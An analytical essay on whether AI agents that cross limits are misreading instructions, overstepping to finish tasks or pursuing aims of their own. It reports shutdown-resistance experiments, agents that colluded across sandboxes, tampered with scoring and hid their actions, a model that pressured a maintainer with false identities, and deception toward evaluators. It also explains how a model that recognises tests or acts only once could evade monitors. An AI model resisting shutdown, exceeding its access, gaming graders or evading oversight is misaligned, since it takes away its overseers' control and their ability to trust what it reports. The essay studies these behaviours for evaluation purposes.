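Both studies found capable models at opposite ends of the scale. In *PropensityBench*, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by almost 70 percentage points, and Huang and colleagues found a similar contrast between those models' successors. The developer may matter more than ability. Google's three models in *PropensityBench* averaged 75% under pressure, and OpenAI's four averaged 26%. The gap may reflect differences in safety training, which neither an autonomy threshold nor a chat rating measures.

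*PropensityBench* and Huang and colleagues report opposite patterns for reasoning models. In *PropensityBench*, OpenAI's three reasoning models used the forbidden tool in 10.5% to 33.2% of runs under pressure, compared with 46.1% for GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering. Without pressure, however, GPT-4o's rate was 4.7%, lower than that of two of the three reasoning models. The Qwen comparison is better evidence about reasoning itself, because the OpenAI models differ in far more than reasoning. *PropensityBench* is more informative about how models act when they are given an explicit rule and have a tool available. The two results could both be right if reasoning strengthens a model's preferences in open questions but also helps it apply a clear prohibition.

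### What thirteen models can settle

Suppose someone found a correlation of 0.5 between autonomy and power-seeking in 13 models. That sounds like a substantial link. The usual way to find its margin of error is to convert the correlation r into a quantity z whose error is easier to calculate, and then convert the limits back:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with 95% limits at z ± 1.96 / √(n − 3)

Here n is the number of models. For r = 0.5, z is 0.55, and with 13 models the margin is 1.96 / √10, or 0.62. The limits for z are −0.07 and 1.17, which convert to correlations of about −0.07 and 0.82, so the true relationship could be absent or very strong.

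The formula also assumes that the models are independent, but models from one company tend to share data and training methods. The 13 models come from eight companies, with five from Alibaba and two from DeepSeek. If each company counted only once, the interval would widen to between −0.32 and 0.89. Asking each model more questions would not narrow it much, because the main limit is the number of models. For a correlation of 0.5, an interval of about 0.4 to 0.6 would require around 250 independent models, far more than exist at the frontier.

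Even a precise correlation would describe only the models built so far. The relationship could change within one model generation if developers began training models on long tasks and rewarding them for getting past every obstacle, or penalizing them for crossing limits.

### Necessary, sufficient or informative

Crossing a threshold is necessary for a property if every system with the property crosses it, and sufficient if every system that crosses has the property. Crossing may also be merely informative, meaning that it changes the probability that a system has the property, sometimes only slightly. Suppose that 10% of systems seek power, and that 80% of these cross a threshold, along with 60% of the rest. Then about 13% of the systems that cross seek power, only slightly more than the 10% among all systems.

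No current threshold is necessary for either property, but they differ in what crossing them implies.

| What a system or company achieves | Goal-directedness | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Replication, one step at a time | Informative | Not sufficient, and little information |
| Replication from start to finish, in a changing world | Nearly sufficient | Not sufficient, and an unknown amount of information |
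| Research automation, by replacing the staff | Nearly sufficient for the whole system, but not for each model in it | Not sufficient, and an unknown amount of information |
| Research automation, by speeding up progress | Weakly informative | Not sufficient, and little information |

A system can be fully goal-directed on Everitt and colleagues' measure and still be too weak to replicate. Replication doesn't show goal-directedness either, since computer worms have spread across networks for decades by following a fixed routine. The early definition of the replication threshold also required an agent to support itself and cope with changes in the world. A system that managed this for months would be adapting towards a goal almost by definition, and Soares's argument works well in that case. It works less well for a benchmark like RepliBench, where the testers decide which step comes next.

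Small models can attempt actions they lack the ability to carry out. Qwen 3 8B chose the forbidden self-proliferation tools in 77.2% of runs, while the far more capable o3 did so in 8.8%. So a model can overstep as B does without being able to replicate. Being able to replicate doesn't make a system power-seeking either, because A would copy itself if asked and then stop. A system that copied itself without permission would be seeking power, but a propensity evaluation is needed to find out whether it would do so.

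If AI replaced a whole research staff, it would have to keep projects on course for months, through many failed experiments. The system as a whole would then be goal-directed, at least towards assigned goals. No single model in it would have to be, since Drexler's bounded services could cross the threshold together. OpenAI's High threshold implies less goal-directedness, because an assistant for every researcher leaves the researchers in charge of direction. A threshold based on faster progress implies even less, because better coding tools could speed up research without any model doing a long task.

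**Research automation and power-seeking.** Models that could not replace a research staff have already taken more access than their tasks needed, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in the *SysAdmin* tests, so crossing the research automation threshold is not necessary for power-seeking. It is sufficient only if good research requires overriding limits or having aims of one's own, and neither side of the argument has established whether it does. Crossing the threshold may still change how likely power-seeking is, but the direction is uncertain. A system that can run a laboratory will notice more ways around an obstacle, including forbidden ones, but it may also understand better what people would object to.

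Ability is much closer to being necessary for causing harm than for having the disposition to seek power. Qwen 3 8B may choose a self-proliferation tool whenever someone gives it one, but it can't build the tool. A power-seeking system is easier to stop if it can neither support itself nor influence the training of its successors. This is a good reason for companies to set thresholds by ability, even though the thresholds can't identify which systems seek power.

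## Telling apart systems that behave alike

When an AI agent does something forbidden, its log records the act but not the reason. Suppose the hospital tells a system to finish the archive by Friday and to "keep payroll separate". The computing budget runs out on the fifth day, and the system finishes the job on the payroll machines. At least four explanations fit that log:

- The system misread the instruction. It took "keep payroll separate" to mean that payroll files shouldn't get mixed up with the archive, and borrowed the machines in good faith. Even A could make this mistake.
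- The system was playing a role. It treated the situation as a puzzle or a story, where a password in a log file is a clue.
- The system was overzealous. It understood the limit and crossed it to finish the job, as B would.
- The system had an aim of its own, and the archive gave it an opportunity, as C would.

The hospital could fix a misreading by rewriting one sentence, but no rewording would make C safe.

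### Changing one condition at a time

A tester can narrow down the explanations by running the same scene again with one thing changed. The password test for separating B from C varied the budget and the password's lifetime. Five broader changes cover more of the explanations:

1. State the limit clearly. The new instruction is not to use the payroll machines for anything, even if the archive stays unfinished.
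2. Remove the task's reward. The system learns that another team has already finished the archive, so extra computing power gains it nothing.
3. Change the assigned goal. The system now has to print staff badges, and the obstacle is a locked photo database.
4. Offer a resource that is useless to the task. The budget is ample, and the notes contain the login for a cloud account that the archive doesn't need.
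5. Repeat the test across unrelated tasks, with different staff, machines and obstacles.

The table assumes that all four systems used the payroll machines the first time, and that C doesn't suspect a test.

| Change | A, after misreading the limit | B | C | Role-playing system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the limit clearly | Stops | Crosses it | Crosses it | Stops, or treats the warning as part of the puzzle |
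| Remove the task's reward | Leaves the machines alone | Leaves the machines alone | Takes the access anyway | Takes the access if the scene still points to it |
| Change the assigned goal | Takes what the new instructions seem to allow | Takes whatever the new job needs | Goes after payroll again | Follows the new scene |
| Offer a useless resource | Leaves it | Leaves it | Takes it if it serves C's aim | Takes it if it looks important |
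| Repeat across unrelated tasks | Errs where instructions are vague | Oversteps where a task is blocked | Takes what serves the same aim, blocked or not | Misbehaves where the scene resembles a story |

A clearly stated limit separates A from B and C, and the next three changes separate B from C. The role-playing system is harder to identify because its behaviour depends on how the scenario is presented. A tester can check for it by keeping the incentives the same and making the scenario less dramatic, for instance by placing the password among forty others in a configuration file. B would still find and use the password, but a system following a story might not.

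In practice it is hard to change only one thing. *Why did my model do that?*, an account of several investigations into models' motives, describes such changes as by far the most effective way to check a hypothesis, but notes the difficulty of knowing what a given change alters. For example, making a limit clearer also makes it more prominent, and may make it look more like a test. The investigators therefore recommend combining several methods whose errors are unlikely to coincide. They also found a case that none of the four explanations above covers, in which DeepSeek R1 deceived because it was staying consistent with an earlier history that had been constructed for it.

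Testers need to design the original scene as carefully as the changes they make to it. According to *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, they can easily overlook conflicting instructions or nudges in a scene, and then their investigation finds those instead of the model's motives. The best-known dispute over a model's motives began with such a scene.

### The dispute over shutdown

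In 2025 Palisade Research reported that some models sabotaged their own shutdown. As Thorstad (2026) describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Palisade gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, and each model ran a command to get the next problem. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would trigger a script that shut the model down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it managed to go on answering questions afterwards. Some press coverage suggested the models might have a "survival drive".

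The first version of this test couldn't distinguish any of the four explanations from the others. The models were told to finish the problems and weren't told to allow the shutdown, so carrying on was arguably what they had been asked to do. Palisade then added increasingly strong instructions to allow the shutdown.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test that the company's interpretability team ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version. The team used a stricter measure, counting the model as compliant only if it immediately ran the shutdown command, so even pausing to save its answers counted against it. The team also made changes that correspond to rows of the table. In one version, it stated that the shutdown took priority over the task. In another, it moved the shutdown to after the task, when complying would no longer keep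 the model from finishing. In a third, it raised the stakes by telling the model that a newer one would replace it.

BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week project, later repeated two of the conditions on OpenAI's o4-mini, with 100 runs each. The table below gives the results, with Palisade's figures as Thorstad reports them. The last column counts successful resistance in Palisade's and BlueDot's tests, and any failure to comply immediately in Google DeepMind's.

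| Experiment | Instruction about shutdown | Model | Resistance or non-compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade | None | o3, GPT-5, Grok 4 | 88% to 95% |
| Palisade | Comply | GPT-5 | 0% |
| Palisade | Comply | o3 | 2% |
| Palisade | Comply | Grok 4 | 72% |
| Palisade | Comply even if the task suffers | Grok 4 | 67% |
| Palisade | Put compliance above every other instruction | Grok 4 | 2% |
| Google DeepMind | None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% |
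| Google DeepMind | Comply | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% |
| Google DeepMind | Put compliance first, and keep running the command | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | The same, with a threat to wipe and replace the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | Shut down once the task is finished | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini | 0% |
| BlueDot | Comply | o4-mini | 15% |
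| BlueDot | Google DeepMind's clearer wording | o4-mini | 0% |

Google DeepMind concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive. The same user had told Gemini to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown, without saying which took priority. When the instructions made the priority clear, Gemini behaved like A. It also complied when the shutdown came after the task. B would comply in that case too, but a system with a survival drive should still resist. The team called the problem a risk of accidents, in which neither the user nor the model intends harm.

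Palisade told critics who blamed the instructions that ambiguity could not be the whole explanation, because stricter wording lowered resistance without eliminating it. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, Palisade thought the most likely cause was that some models had learned during training to put finishing tasks above following instructions. That explanation describes B, so the two groups disagreed about whether the models were more like A or B, and neither thought the experiment had found a C.

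Grok 4 is the best evidence for Palisade's reading. It resisted in 67% of runs even when told that the shutdown should go ahead at the expense of the task, an instruction that is hard to misread. But it resisted in only 2% when told that compliance took priority over every other instruction. A system can apparently behave like B under one instruction and like A under a more insistent one, so A and B may differ in degree, according to how strongly each weighs a limit against its task.

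However, the published figures for Grok 4 conflict. Live Science reports that the stricter wording raised its resistance from 93% to 97%. The position of the instruction may account for some of the difference, though neither account confirms this. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), Palisade found that most models resisted more when the order to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. The system prompt is supposed to outrank the user, so if the models had only been unsure which order took priority, moving the shutdown order there should have reduced their resistance.

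The evidence for a survival drive is thinner. Palisade saw the most resistance when it told models "you will never run again", according to ARY News' *Palisade Research reveals AI models have their own survival drive*. In Google DeepMind's tests, threatening to wipe and replace the model had no effect. Both results could be right if a threat changes behavior only when the instructions leave the model some room to decide. Google DeepMind's result is also hard to interpret. The team added the threat to provoke any instinct for self-preservation, but Thorstad points out that it also gives the model a reason for the shutdown, which could make compliance more likely.

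The team changed two things at once when it clarified the instructions. Gemini sometimes stopped issuing commands altogether because it treated that as the way to accept a shutdown, and the strict measure counted this as non-compliance. The new wording therefore set the priority and also told the model to keep running the command. This second change may account for some of the rise in compliance from 84% to 100%.

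### Treating the shutdown as a puzzle

Google DeepMind also looked for role-play by having a second copy of Gemini classify the model's written reasoning. When the instructions didn't mention shutdown, 33% of the non-compliant runs included reasoning about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. When the instructions told the model to comply, that share rose to 89%.

The rise looks as if the instruction had encouraged role-play, but the number of such runs fell. Without the instruction, 930 runs were non-compliant, about 310 of them with remarks about a hidden challenge and 620 without. With it, 160 were non-compliant, about 140 with such remarks and 20 without. A plain order to comply therefore removed nearly all the ordinary cases but only about half of those in which the model suspected a puzzle. (The remarks don't prove that the suspicion caused the behaviour, and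 Gemini was classifying its own reasoning, though people checked a sample.)

In the discussion below the post, one of the investigators compared the model to an escape-room player who reaches for a key and hears a voice announce that taking it will end the game early. Most players would assume the announcement was part of the game. The analogy also shows why role-play is hard to separate from B's behaviour, since solving the puzzle and finishing the task required the same act. In the runs where Gemini disobeyed the order, it also wrote that it had to complete its main task or save its progress.

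Critics in the same discussion weren't satisfied with the team's conclusion. One argued that a model that disables its shutdown to finish some maths is already reasoning in the worrying way, because being switched off interferes with nearly any task. People can forbid the acts of this kind that they think of, but they won't think of them all. A model that concludes anew in every session that survival and resources would help with its current job might be about as dangerous as one with a lasting aim.

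The reply was that the source of the goal matters a great deal. If a model's goals come from its instructions, developers can add a constraint that takes precedence, and the experiment suggests that models would respect it. A constraint would not override a lasting aim of the model's own so easily. The two sides mostly agreed about what had happened in the experiment but disagreed about whether B is much safer than C, which depends on how reliably people can state the limits in advance. Google DeepMind did not claim that its own wording would work in other settings.

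Another participant suggested replacing the maths problems with a goal instilled by fine-tuning (additional training). An investigator expected a model trained this way to resist more strongly. If a model given a lasting aim still complied in every condition, testers would know that the test couldn't detect a C.

Thorstad thinks none of this supports the claim that future systems would resist shutdown when their actions threatened a catastrophe. Nothing serious was at stake in the maths problems, and the evidence comes from a single task. Most of the remaining resistance came from one model, and clearer instructions reduced it further. But BlueDot's finding of no resistance in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%. None of these experiments tested the last two changes in the table, a useless resource and a series of unrelated tasks.

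### Motives in the Hugging Face break-in

Investigators of a real incident have to work with conditions that nobody set up for their investigation. According to The Indian Express's summary of the outside review by METR and Redwood Research, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face involved agents that OpenAI had given cybersecurity tasks in separate sandboxes and expected to work independently. The agents found a way to communicate, divided up the work and shared what they discovered. Some of the tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended, so the agents looked for other ways to satisfy the evaluation. Some tried to interfere with the scoring, and others explored ways to hide what they were doing. Many reached Hugging Face while searching for information that would help.

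A misreading is more plausible here than it would be at the hospital, because the agents were assigned to attack computers and could mistake an outside system for part of the exercise. The attempts at concealment are evidence against a misreading, since a system that thinks it has permission has little reason to hide. But they don't distinguish B from C, because both could benefit from hiding a forbidden act.

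The agents' behavior on the impossible tasks suggests B. In the table, B oversteps when a task is blocked, and the agents' searches were about the tasks they were stuck on. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the "AI as Normal Technology" view, reach a similar conclusion. They note that the agents were still working on their assigned tasks and that people could intervene, and they see little evidence so far that agents have persistent goals of their own.

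Public accounts have given two purposes for the break-in, getting the solutions and learning how the test was graded. An agent after the solutions is trying to complete the task it was given, while an agent studying the grader may care about the grade itself. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* divides the second kind further, into models that please the grader as an end in itself and models that do so to accomplish something else later. The post considers the first more likely in current models.

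A system that seeks good grades for their own sake is hard to place in the table. It fits the description of C because it has an aim that nobody assigned and that carries over between tasks. But it would behave like B in most rows, because it stops when there is no more credit to gain and pursues whatever the new task rewards. To distinguish it from B, a tester would have to create a case where getting a good grade differs from doing the task well, for instance by letting the system discover that the grader will mark a certain wrong answer as correct. B would still give the right answer if it cares about the task.

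Training may have produced this behaviour. Lebanon 24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* cites an MIT Technology Review report that OpenAI's researchers traced the behaviour to training that had rewarded it. This account is third-hand, but it resembles Palisade's explanation of shutdown resistance, which is that training rewarded models for finishing tasks and they learned to give less weight to instructions.

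The number of agents complicates the comparison with A, B and C. OpenAI was running hundreds of agents, and they shared their discoveries. If one agent finds a way into a system and tells the others, they can use it for tasks that the first agent never had. The group then keeps and reuses access, as C would, even if every agent in it is a B that stops caring when its own task ends. An investigator applying the table therefore has to decide whether the agent or the group has the motive.

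Rerunning the evaluation under changed conditions would give better evidence than the log. If the agents left outside systems alone when every task was solvable, that would support B. If they still collected access that was useless for their tasks, that would support C. The answer also affects the remedy. The Indian Express notes that weak containment calls for stronger security, and badly specified objectives call for better alignment. It says the case for slowing frontier development becomes much stronger only if systems begin to defeat serious attempts to control them.

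### Incidents defined without a motive

An operator who has to contain an incident can't wait for such experiments. In October 2026 three US agencies proposed a category that doesn't require them. The standards agency NIST worked with the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA on voluntary practices for organisations that train or test what the agencies call super intelligence (SI) agents. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they define an "SI control incident" as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those policies, controls or measures can be explicit or implicit, but they must be there to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight.

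"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action. The definition doesn't depend on what the agent was trying to achieve. If using the payroll machines was significant, the action at the hospital would count as a control incident under all four explanations. That includes A's misreading, because an implicit policy is enough.

This makes the category practical, because an operator can decide from logs and instructions whether to shut an agent down, even without knowing what drove it. But the number of control incidents doesn't measure how many systems are power-seeking. A developer could reduce incidents by writing clearer instructions while a C remained in use.

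Under the agencies' definition, an action counts as instructed if it results from a prompt injection (a malicious order hidden in material the agent reads) or from a back door planted in the model. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company objects that this leaves a blind spot for the organisations that such agents harm. An expert at another security company, whose article Lebanon 24 summarises, thinks the distinction will be hard to apply because an agent's intent is often unknown when an incident happens. At that point an investigator has the agent's identity, its permissions and a record of its actions. Here too, changing a condition could help, since an agent that misbehaves only when a particular document is present was probably following that document.

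Other parts of the guidance would help an investigator establish a motive later. According to the National Law Review, the agencies recommend preserving the model's weights, its environment and the actions that the safeguards rejected, as far as the investigation needs them. With these, an investigator could rerun the incident and change one condition at a time. The agencies also want voluntary reports to focus on the unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them. They warn against recovering from an incident during training in a way that makes future misconduct harder to detect, which could happen if a model learned to avoid only the acts that people had caught.

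Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, argues that incident records should separate observed behaviour from hypotheses about intent, and that an agent's fluent account of its own actions can't replace the logs. Its example is UK AISI tests in July 2026, in which agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. In one run, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI found no resulting harm. The agents had internet access and reduced safeguards, so the rate doesn't describe ordinary products. The actions would probably meet the agencies' definition whatever the agents' motives were.

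### Reading a goal from the inside

White-box evidence might reveal a motive more directly, if a system's aim leaves a trace in its internal activations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026) used both this kind of evidence and behavioural tests to study GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The model moved one step at a time towards a goal square in a grid, which it could see in full as text. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, some open and some as full of walls as a maze.

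The behavioural part included two of the changes discussed above. When the researchers rotated or mirrored the grids, which made them look different but no harder, performance didn't change significantly. In another version, the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. The researchers then made the key a useless resource by removing the door. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its moves off the best route went towards it.

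In the table, collecting a useless resource is a sign of C. The researchers suggest that the model took the keys for a more ordinary reason, having learned in training that keys usually matter in games. This is close to role-play. A tester who offers an agent a spare password should therefore also offer something equally eye-catching but of no use to anyone, and compare how often the agent takes each.

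To study the model's internals, the researchers trained probes to identify what was in each square from the model's activations. On 11 × 11 grids, a linear probe, the simplest kind, was right about 39% of the time, while a small neural network was right about 76% of the time. The decoded maps were imprecise, but they placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, even on the largest grids.

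On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map decoded from the model's activations. In those cases, the model may have been heading for the goal with a faulty idea of where things were. An observer who saw only the moves might have concluded that it was making less effort. Probes can therefore help distinguish weak ability from weak pursuit of a goal.

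The researchers could also decode some of the model's plans. After the model had reasoned about its move, a probe predicted the next step correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Predictions of five steps in a row were most accurate when based on activations recorded before the reasoning, but only 7% were correct, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The activations therefore contained some information about later steps, but not enough to decode a long plan.

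A probe may decode a goal from a model even if that goal doesn't drive the model's actions. A house sitter knows where the owners keep their jewellery, and a mind reader could learn the location from her, but that doesn't mean she wants to take it. In the grid experiments, the prompt stated the goal, so any model that understood the prompt would have to represent the goal in some form, whether or not it was trying to reach it.

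To find out whether a representation drives behaviour, researchers have to change it and see whether the behaviour changes too. The study did this with activation patching, which replaces some of the activations in one run with those from another. The agent or the goal was in a different place in the second run, so the model's choice of move should have shifted if the patched activations were guiding it. Patching a single layer at the positions where the probes had decoded the map did not change the model's choices. They changed only when the researchers patched every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the move. The researchers describe these experiments as preliminary and leave open whether the map drives the model's choices. The probes may have decoded a copy of the map that the model was not using, or the model may have stored the information in so many places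 that changing one made no difference.

Finding C's aim this way would be even harder. The researchers knew where the goal square was, so they could label thousands of examples and train a probe on them. Nobody has labelled examples of a system's hidden aim. Testers could train a model to have a hidden aim and build a probe from that, but they would have to show that the probe also works on systems that acquired their aims differently.

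### Which systems a tester can separate now

The clearest distinction evaluators can draw is between a system that misread a limit and one that overrode it. To draw it, they need to state the limit more clearly, in one sentence, and run the test enough times. This worked on Gemini, o3 and o4-mini in the shutdown experiments. It also showed that Grok 4 kept resisting after other models had stopped, although conflicting figures make it unclear how much insistence Grok 4 needed.

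Role-play can be only partly distinguished from B. Restaging a scene can show that a model responds to dramatic details, and written reasoning sometimes shows it treating the scene as a game. Neither is conclusive, and some models' full reasoning is hidden. *Why did my model do that?* found that the changes that ruled out self-preservation in DeepSeek R1 gave the same results in o3, but it reports less confidence about o3 because the model's full chain of thought wasn't visible.

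Testers can in principle tell B from C, provided C acts on its aim during the test. The best evidence so far is that models shut down without protest once they had finished their task. This counts against a strong drive to survive, but not against other aims, such as collecting access. To detect those aims, testers would have to offer models resources that don't help with the task, repeat this in many unrelated settings, and check that the models weren't choosing the resources merely because they stood out.

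None of these changes separates A from a C that recognises tests. Every prediction for C in the table depends on C expecting to gain something from the forbidden act. If C believes that people are watching and would restrict it afterwards, it does best to respect the clear limit, leave the useless password alone and shut down when told to. It would do so in all five rows, so adding more conditions would only produce more misleading evidence that it is an A. Reruns after an incident have the same weakness, perhaps to a greater degree, because a scenario repeated with small changes is easy to recognise as an experiment.

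## Reaching a classification from both kinds of evidence

Developers have to decide whether to release a model even though no test can yet rule out a C that behaves well because it expects people to be watching. To handle this, developers' frameworks have them first assess whether the model can cause the harm in question. What the model tends to do matters only if the answer is yes or unclear.

### How propensity enters the rules

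Google has the most explicit rules. It accepts the risk from any model below all its capability levels, whatever the model's dispositions.

If a model reaches the Stealth and Situational Awareness level, Google can accept the risk of deploying it by judging either that safeguards have reduced the risk far enough or that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that significant harm from misalignment would require. In the second case, Google can rely on a finding about propensity instead of safeguards on the model's behaviour, though it must still consider the security around the model adequate. This rule is meant for systems like A.

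Google does not have that option at the two critical levels for machine learning research. There, it can accept the risk only if its safeguards are good enough, and it must justify the decision with a safety case, a structured argument that deployment is safe. Propensities are still considered, but only as one factor in judging how much risk remains. A reassuring propensity result can therefore be enough to accept the risk when the possible harm is significant, but not when it is severe. That limit seems sensible, given how much a measured rate can miss. But Google does not define "very unlikely" numerically, and it requires these judgements only before external release or high-risk internal use, not before further training.

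Anthropic recommends something closer to a sliding scale. When sabotage by a model is merely plausible, the developer's argument can be fairly simple and rest mostly on what the model can't do. As the risk gets harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the argument to combine several kinds of support:

- restrictions inside the company that limit the model's chances to commit sabotage
- tests showing that the model can't commit irreversible sabotage, which generally means sabotage that nobody notices
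- monitoring of how the model behaves and how staff use it
- evidence that the model lacks the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage its users.

Only the last of these is about disposition. Once a model crosses the threshold for automated research, Anthropic also asks the developer to argue that nobody has trained dangerous goals into the model, even by accident, or that it is otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own. Anthropic wants very high standards of evidence for this argument, because AI systems might have done much of the research behind it and could have tampered with that research.

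The European Union's code of practice allows companies to include propensities when they define risk tiers but doesn't require it. But it lists power-seeking among the propensities that can be a source of risk, so companies have a reason to look for it even if none of their tiers depends on it.

### Anthropic's rating of Mythos 5

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses misalignment in high-stakes settings, focusing on Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic considers eight ways a model could do lasting damage, such as poisoning the training data of later models or copying itself out of the company. It rates the overall risk as low, up from very low in February.

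Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary, quotes Anthropic's definition of misalignment, which applies to a single computation in a given context rather than to a whole model. A computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it, for instance as unethical or illegal. Honest mistakes don't count. This definition is agency-based because it depends on what drives the behaviour. However, nobody has the full understanding the definition requires, and Anthropic accepts that a misaligned computation may not be observable.

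To get from this definition to a rating, Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds and multiplies three factors for each:

risk = Σ (P × H × U)

P is the probability that a given kind of misalignment occurs, and H is the expected harm if it does. U is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent, and Σ sums over the three kinds. The estimates are in words, not numbers. The table follows *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong forum post that reconstructs the argument.

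| Kind of misalignment | Probability (P) | Harm if it occurs (H) | Share not prevented (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since people have seen it | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No estimate | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low when combined with harm | Low when combined with probability | Low |

Testers should come across pervasive misalignment because it would appear in a broad range of situations, but they could miss context-dependent misalignment because it occurs only in narrow conditions.

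B belongs in the first row. On the LessWrong post's reading, Anthropic finds the misbehaviour it has seen concerning but not catastrophic, and thinks it comes from models trying to do well at their tasks. C belongs in one of the other rows, depending on how selective it is. Zvi points out that the context in "context-dependent" could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. Testers would then see no misbehaviour whether or not the model was a C.

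The conclusion depends most heavily on Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. Anthropic has seen no severe misalignment, but without this claim, that would be much weaker evidence that there is none. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

The evidence for the claim is that the models did badly in tests of skills such as reasoning without writing it down and disguising their actions. But a model with strong covert abilities might deliberately do badly on such tests. Anthropic's February report instead began its case with expectations based on earlier models and training, followed by an assessment of the model's alignment, but by August Anthropic had put ability first.

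Anthropic also argues that its safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm, because a model attempting something catastrophic would have to try many times. Monitors would be watching during some of those attempts and would catch at least one, and staff would then step in. If monitors have a 10% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, they have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of catching at least one of 30 attempts, but only a 10% chance of catching a model that tries once. The argument is therefore strong when applied to a B that oversteps whenever its task is blocked, but weak when applied to a C that waits for one good opportunity.

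Zvi doubts that Anthropic would notice in time, because it had already been slow to notice real break-ins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during misconfigured tests. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of them. It found the fourth in August, although the incident dated from January. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts then turned up no others as severe. That is good evidence that such incidents are rare, but the seven-month delay supports Zvi's objection. (Misreading is a plausible explanation for these cases, since Claude's instructions described the setting as a simulation without internet access.)

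The rating also came before Anthropic had reviewed another set of transcripts, from UK AISI's cyber tests. In those tests, with internet access and reduced safeguards, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That rate fits the "high" probability in the first row of the table, so the low rating depends on the harm from such actions staying small.

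Accounts differ on why Anthropic raised the rating. According to Zvi, Anthropic thought its claims alone would justify "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* attributes the change to Mythos 5's behaviour in tests. For example, the model misled evaluators about the quality of its work and shut down a rival agent when several were competing in a shared workspace. Both explanations could be true, since such behaviour is a reason to be less certain. The behaviour also looks more like B than C, because the model was competing over its assigned work.

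Zvi also objects that the assessment concentrates on harm a model intends and neglects harm that is a by-product of pursuing something else. He considers by-product harm the larger part of what went wrong at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. The objection matters for B because its harm is nearly always a by-product.

METR gave an outside opinion on Anthropic's evidence, without adding new tests of the models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi says that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is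 low.

### Meta's unpublished power-seeking results

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a smaller model that writes and reasons about code. Meta rated the model's risk as "moderate" and released its weights for anyone to download.

Meta concluded from comparisons of ability that releasing Code World Model would add little to the risk from models people could already download. It tested the model against three capable open models in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons. Code World Model solved 10 of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, and the others solved between 7 and 11. None of the four fully took over any of the ten practice machines. In biology and chemistry, Meta's model generally did about as well as the others or worse. A comparison like this can justify one more release, but it can't establish that the existing models are safe.

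Meta also tested three propensities but published results only for honesty. Meta used a benchmark of 1,000 scenarios that pressure a model to contradict what it knows. Where Meta could establish what the model knew, the final answer was honest 44.8% of the time, counting evasive answers as honest. The best of the other models scored 87.3%.

The other two propensities were power-seeking and corrigibility failures, where a model resists human correction. Meta writes that it found nothing concerning, but that its research is "still too nascent for meaningful interpretation", so it left the results out. Leaving them out was reasonable, since a low rate from an immature test could reassure people too much. But without the results, readers can't treat "nothing concerning" as evidence, because they don't know what the model had a chance to do or how often it did it.

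The "moderate" rating therefore doesn't place the model in any agency-based category. It applies to the two areas of misuse, and A and C would have received the same rating if their abilities had matched this model's. Meta has another reason to rely on ability when it releases a model's weights, because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it and change its propensities. Even a new system prompt can change them. Honesty rose from 44.8% to about 57% when Meta instructed the model to reason through conflicts between its knowledge and its instructions.

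### Ability, access or motive

If developers test ability first and find that a system can't do the harm, they can skip the hardest question, whether it is an A or a C, because it is acceptable either way. An ability threshold is a cautious limit because it treats every system above it as potentially dangerous. This argument fails if testers underestimate what a system can do, as OpenAI admits it did before the Hugging Face break-in.

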